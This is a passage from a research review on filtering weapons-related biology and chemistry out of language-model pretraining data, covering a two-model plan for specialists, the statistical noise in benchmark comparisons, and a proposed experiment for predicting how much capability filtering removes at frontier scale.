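In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on the models' abilities in those areas, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved the results. But he thought making a model truly unhelpful with such weapons would probably require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which could make the model far less useful for science. He also expected filtering to become less reliable as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

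Wei's statement may describe results similar to those in Chen and colleagues' positive report from the same company a few months earlier, although the two seem to contradict each other. Chen and colleagues' filter lowered accuracy on weapons questions by 2.9 points without measurably harming performance on natural science. That result could reasonably seem a success to a researcher but a small effect to someone responsible for preventing misuse.

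O'Brien welcomed Wei's account but thought it left out too much to change anyone's mind about filtering. He asked how far dangerous abilities and adjacent knowledge had each fallen compared with an unfiltered model, and whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages of filtering. He also asked whether the tests were exam questions or realistic tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

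He especially wanted to know what had replaced the removed text, because using general biology text as the replacement had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge in his own project. If Anthropic used unrelated text instead, it may have overestimated how much capability filtering removes.

### A separate model for specialists

O'Brien proposed making two models from one filtered pretraining run. The first would go to more than 99% of users and be useful for biology up to perhaps the first year of a PhD. The developer would train a copy of it further on the removed text and offer that copy only to registered specialists.

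Roland and colleagues' experiments support this plan. They trained a shared model on general text, then trained separate copies or small add-ons on one specialist domain each, mixed with general text. At 800 million parameters, both the copies and the add-ons did about as well on the specialist domains as models that had seen the same material throughout pretraining. The add-ons also performed about as well as separately filtered models at sizes up to 5 billion parameters. However, each domain was tiny, at about 40 million tokens for the 800-million-parameter models. Restoring knowledge of a large part of biology would take far more training and might work less well.

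A developer could offer a filtered model for general use and a second model that gives vetted scientists the missing knowledge. Most users would never notice the gap, but the developer would have to run two services and decide who counts as a specialist. A student or a scientist at a small institution might struggle to get access. The plan also doesn't stop the general model from looking up what was filtered out.

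### Weighing Anthropic's account against the trend

Wei's account and the published trend use different standards of success. Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, compared filtered models with unfiltered ones of the same size, while Wei wanted a model that would be no real help with weapons. A filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still be more dangerous than earlier models. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than the version without risk-reduction measures but better than its predecessor. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, the gap on viral mutations widened by 0.125 while the filtered models improved by 0.071.

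How the cost changes with scale depends on the developer's standard. If the aim is only to make each model less useful for weapons than it would be without filtering, the trend suggests that the same threshold, or perhaps even a higher one, will be enough for larger models. If the aim is to keep every model below a fixed level of dangerous ability, the filter probably has to become stricter with each generation and remove more adjacent knowledge.

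Wei gave no scores, model sizes or description of the filters, so we can't tell from his statement how large the loss would be. The published experiments are better evidence on whether larger models overcome a filter by learning from what it missed. In those experiments, filtered models of up to 5 billion parameters have not caught up with unfiltered ones. But the experiments don't cover models that search the web, the case where Wei's doubts are most convincing.

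O'Brien wrote in his reply that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to measure how filtering scales but lacked the compute, and hoped to do it in the second half of 2026. No such study seems to have appeared yet. Roland and colleagues' experiment partly addresses this question, but they removed ready-made collections of documents instead of using a classifier to find the target domain in a web crawl. Their results therefore don't show how low the classifier's threshold would have to be at each model size.

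## How well can small runs predict the cost of filtering a frontier model?

No published experiment compares filtered and unfiltered pretraining in language models above about 7 billion parameters, so any estimate for a frontier model must be extrapolated. The table compares the training compute of the main studies with that of a frontier run. It uses 6 × parameters × tokens to approximate the number of operations in each study, and an estimate of 5 × 10^26 operations for the largest current runs, which Mohri and colleagues take from a 2025 source.

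| Study | Model sizes filtered | Largest model | Compute of largest run | Frontier run is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 6 | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10^20 | 1,300,000 |
| Longpre and colleagues | 1 | 1.5 billion | 1.7 × 10^21 | 300,000 |
| Roland and colleagues | 7 | 5 billion | 3 × 10^21 | 170,000 |
| Maiwald and colleagues (proteins) | 5 | 3 billion | 5.7 × 10^21 | 90,000 |
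| O'Brien and colleagues | 1 | 6.9 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 22,000 |
| Tice and colleagues | 1 | 6.9 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 22,000 |

The two studies closest to a frontier run each tested only one model size, so they give no trend to extrapolate. Rathi and Radford found a trend across six sizes spanning about an 890-fold range of compute (three orders of magnitude). That trend would have to hold for another six orders of magnitude to reach a frontier run. The gap will probably widen. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast that frontier runs will use 10^29 operations by 2030, 200 times the current estimate.

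### Noise in benchmark scores

A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers half of 164 questions correctly, where the standard error is 4 percentage points.

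The standard error of the difference between two models with similar scores is √2 times that of a single model's score. An observed difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors. A *true* difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to give a significant result four times out of five. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating this kind of limit before running a test. The table gives this limit, in percentage points, for models that score about 50%. The last row is for a test of two of MMLU's 57 subjects, such as the high-school and college biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues used, and assumes that the subjects are about equal in size.

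| Test | Questions | Standard error of one score | Smallest significant difference | Smallest true difference found four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,000 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Two MMLU subjects | 500 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 |

Measurements are noisiest in the subjects where filtering should cause the most unintended capability loss. If a filter lowered a model's biology score by five points, a 500-question test would usually fail to detect the drop.

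Comparing the two models question by question makes smaller differences detectable, because the models tend to get the same questions right. If the correlation between their answers is 0.5, every detection threshold in the table falls by 29%, and a loss of 6.3 points on the biology test would be detectable. This comparison requires each model's answer to each question, which anyone can get by running the models that O'Brien and colleagues released.

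These figures cover only the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Scores also vary between training runs that use the same data but different random seeds. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on 25 corpora, three times each. For some corpora, the standard deviation between repeats was as high as 2 points on most tasks. With that much variation, two runs on identical data could differ by 5 points. To detect a true loss of 1 point four times out of five, researchers would need 63 runs with the filter and 63 without. If the standard deviation were 0.5 points, they would need four of each. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model per filter, as did Tice and colleagues.

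### Errors in the exponent

Loss on held-out text is less noisy than benchmark accuracy, but extrapolation magnifies the remaining noise. If the scaling exponent is 0.05 without a filter and 0.049 with one, the compute slowdown S grows as compute to the power 0.02. A millionfold increase in compute then multiplies S by 10^0.12, or about 1.3. A researcher who missed this difference and forecast a slowdown of 1.2 would find that it was nearly 1.6.

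Suppose two series of models, one filtered and one not, have the six sizes that Rathi and Radford used. If both series follow exact power laws and each measured loss has a random error of 0.2%, the difference between the two fitted exponents has a standard error of about 0.0005. A researcher would therefore only just notice a true difference of 0.001. The next table extends both fitted lines to 5 × 10^26 operations and gives the 95% range for S when the best estimate is 1.2.

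| Random error in each loss | Range for S at frontier scale |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| 0.2% | 0.9 to 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 to 2.8 |

If the measured losses have an error of 0.2%, the filter could save a little compute or waste 40% of it. A 0.2% error isn't especially pessimistic, since chance seems to have shifted one of Welbl and colleagues' losses by 0.4%. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the power law holds up to frontier scale. If the curve bends, as in the U-shaped scaling that Rathi and Radford warn about, even a perfect fit to small models will give the wrong answer.

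Training settings can add an error that repeating the runs doesn't remove. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web corpus and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original corpus gave better results at one learning rate, and the deduplicated one did at a slightly higher rate. Both rates were close to optimal, and the results were averaged over three seeds. The best learning rate depends on the data, so using the same rate for both corpora can favour one of them. Rathi and Radford list one learning rate for each model size, apparently for filtered and unfiltered data alike. Removing a few percent of the text probably changes the best rate very little, but an error of even a fraction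 of a percent in the loss is enough to matter here.

As a low-compute remedy, Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate far below the usual one. Small steps make a dataset's effect on the validation loss depend mainly on whether training on it moves the parameters in a direction that lowers that loss, and less on the curvature effects that make rankings unstable. Across 23 corpora, this raised the rank correlation between 125-million-parameter models and individually tuned billion-parameter models to over 0.95. But a model trained this way is far from its best loss. The method can therefore rank corpora, but it is of little use for estimating how much capability a filter removes.

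### When small models score at chance

Some tests are so hard for small models that a filter has nothing to take away. Suppose that accuracy on a four-option test depends on loss, L, along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(8(L − 2)))

Suppose also that a filter raises the loss by 0.05 nats at every model size. In a small model with a loss of 2.8, accuracy falls by 0.04 points, too little for any benchmark to detect. In larger models with losses of 2.4 and 2.0, it falls by 0.9 and 7.4 points. A researcher who tested only the small model would report that filtering doesn't affect accuracy, while one who tested all three would report a loss of accuracy that grows sharply with scale, even though the filter raises the loss by the same amount in each model.

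One solution is to use the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which can change well before accuracy does. Magnusson and colleagues used small models to predict which corpus would be better for a large model. On two programming tests, predictions based on accuracy were little better than chance, while those based on answer probabilities were right about 80% of the time. Predictions for two mathematics tests did not improve in the same way.

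In filtering experiments, the probability a model gives to the correct answer can mislead. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total probability a model gives to all the options, right and wrong, may show how much text it has seen from the field being tested. A filtered model would give every technical term in that field a lower probability, so the probability of the correct answer could fall even if it remained the most likely option. Comparing the correct option with the wrong ones avoids this problem, but in Magnusson and colleagues' experiments such measures often became informative only in larger models.

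Predicting accuracy from loss is no more reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Filtering also makes loss a less reliable guide to capability. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), pretraining loss corresponds to capability across changes in scale, architecture and tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Filtering changes the data, so a filtered and an unfiltered model with equal loss may differ in capability. Mohri and colleagues mention earlier work in which a quality filter improved benchmark scores without improving the loss on high-quality text. A compute slowdown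 calculated from loss could therefore overstate or understate the lost capability.

### Choosing the better corpus

Developers routinely use small runs to choose training data, and this works fairly well. Magnusson and colleagues tested the practice with 14 model sizes from 4 million to a billion parameters, all trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. Their 25 corpora included well-known web datasets, mixtures of them and versions with stricter quality filters. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that gave a small model the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests also did so at a billion parameters.

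Results from models with 150 million parameters identified the right corpus in about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for choosing data, but the large models used only about 50 times as much compute, and a fifth of the choices were wrong. Many of those were probably near ties, where a wrong choice does little harm.

How well small models predict the better corpus depends heavily on the test. Very small models were enough for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. MMLU also needed little compute, but HellaSwag needed much more. On SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, predictions were poor at every scale. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only unfinished runs of the billion-parameter models themselves predicted better than guessing.

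Small runs predict large-scale results best on tests where different corpora give widely spread scores and repeated runs give similar ones. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which covers 465 models and 30 benchmarks, reports that the ratio of this spread to the noise is highly correlated with whether a small-scale ranking holds at larger scale. A safety filter changes only a small part of the corpus, so the spread is small. A test that easily distinguishes two very different web datasets may be useless for distinguishing a corpus from the same corpus with virology removed.

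Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating. Most fitted a curve for how loss falls with compute, then a second curve for how accuracy depends on loss, and chose the corpus with the higher predicted score. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one model size.

The success of simple ranking is surprising, because a ranking at one model size can never predict that one corpus will overtake another, as unfiltered web text did in Mohri and colleagues' experiments. A fitted curve could in principle predict this, but it needs at least three model sizes, and the same compute could train one larger model, which gives a better prediction. Fitting also adds errors. Magnusson and colleagues infer from this success that overtaking was fairly rare among their corpora. The measured curves did cross often, but it was hard to tell real crossings from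 noise.

### Predicting how much ability a filter costs

A model trained on more biology should know more biology, so there is little doubt that the unfiltered corpus is better for adjacent knowledge. The developer wants to know whether filtering lowers scores by half a point or by five, and small runs are much worse at predicting the size of the drop than at predicting which corpus is better.

Magnusson and colleagues compared their extrapolations with the billion-parameter models' actual accuracy. The five best methods had average errors of 2.6 to 3.2 percentage points. Two methods that predicted accuracy directly from scale missed by 17 and 42 points, and one with five adjustable parameters in its loss curve missed by 65. All of the methods had data from every smaller model, including one trained with almost half the target's compute. Even the best methods' average errors were therefore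 larger than the MMLU loss from any filter in O'Brien and colleagues' study, although they were extrapolating to only a little more than twice the compute.

Part of this error would cancel in a filtering experiment. The cost of filtering is the difference in performance between the unfiltered and filtered models, and a curve that overestimates the first probably overestimates the second too. Magnusson and colleagues don't report how much would cancel, because they were studying how to choose a corpus.

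Other researchers could use their released models to test how the effect of removing a subject changes with scale, without training anything new. They trained models of all 14 sizes on each of several versions of one corpus, Dolma 1.7, including one without code and one without code or mathematics. Researchers could measure the models' loss on physics papers or statistics textbooks, which are close to the removed material, and see whether the gap between models trained with and without that material grows with size. Removing code and mathematics may differ from removing dangerous biology, and a billion parameters is still small, but the test would cover 14 model sizes, while most filtering studies cover one.

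### An experiment that would give a usable estimate

An experiment designed for forecasting could do much better than the existing ones at a similar price. Researchers could train models of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the unfiltered corpus and three filtered versions, using 20 tokens per parameter and three random seeds for each combination. These 60 models would take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations. The researchers would then train two models with 32 billion parameters, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, each taking about as many operations as the 60 smaller models combined. At O'Brien and colleagues' training speed and the hourly price implied by Tice and colleagues' figures, the whole experiment would cost about $440,000, slightly less than O'Brien and colleagues' compute contract.

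Five sizes would show whether the gap between filtered and unfiltered models changes with scale, and the repeats would rule out chance as the cause of any change. If each measured loss had a random error of 0.2%, the estimate of S at frontier scale would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.2 in each direction, compared with 1.4 for a single series of Rathi and Radford's six sizes. The researchers should also tune the learning rate separately for each corpus, at least at the smaller sizes, to rule out a gap caused only by settings that suit one corpus better.

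The main measurement should be loss on several sets of text at increasing distance from the target domain. For a filter on weapons-related biology, these might be harmless virology, cell biology, chemistry and history. Measuring each set separately shows whether loss rose sharply on one subject, which an average could obscure. The researchers should also exclude target-domain words from the calculation so that they don't count the intended increase in loss as a side effect. Rathi and Radford did this for their medical and biology test sets by first sorting the documents and then removing individual tokens that belonged to the wrong subject.

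Testing the filter at three thresholds would show how quickly the capability loss grows as the filter gets stricter. With only one threshold, a small loss might just mean that the filter is mild, and a larger model may need a stricter filter. The strictest threshold should remove far more data than any developer would want to, so that the loss is large enough to measure even in small models.

At one or two model sizes, the researchers should try replacing the removed text with harmless text from the same field, replacing it with general text, and not replacing it at all. Comparing the first two shows what the model loses by training on less text about the field, and comparing the last two shows what it loses by training on less text overall. Without these comparisons, a developer can't tell whether better replacement text would prevent the loss.

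A developer also needs results for both compute-limited and data-limited training. In compute-limited runs, each model reads fresh text once. For data-limited runs, researchers can train on small, heavily repeated samples, as Mohri and colleagues did. This imitates, at a small fraction of the cost, a developer who has run out of text. Without data-limited runs, filtering might appear to cause no loss only because the small models had surplus text, which the largest developers don't have.

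The researchers should test the models both before and after identical post-training. O'Brien and colleagues did no instruction training, because their tests needed only short answers, while Tice and colleagues measured capabilities only after post-training. Testing at both points would separate damage that post-training repairs from damage that lasts. It would also reveal losses that appear only when a model must use its knowledge in a long answer or a practical task.

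Before training the two 32-billion-parameter models, the researchers should publish a forecast of the gap between them, with a margin of error. A curve can fit all the small models and still mispredict the next larger one, and only a run left out of the fit can reveal this. Measuring the gap requires training both the filtered and unfiltered models. Magnusson and colleagues point out that researchers had usually checked their data choices by training one large model on the corpus they chose, which didn't show how the alternative would have performed.

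The largest of the small models would have 8 billion parameters and the final pair would have 32 billion each, so the pair would test the forecast over a 16-fold increase in compute. A frontier run would still use about 4,000 times as much compute as either model in that pair. A frontier developer could reduce this gap to a factor of 100 by training a filtered and an unfiltered model, each with 1% of the compute of its largest run, or 5 × 10^24 operations.
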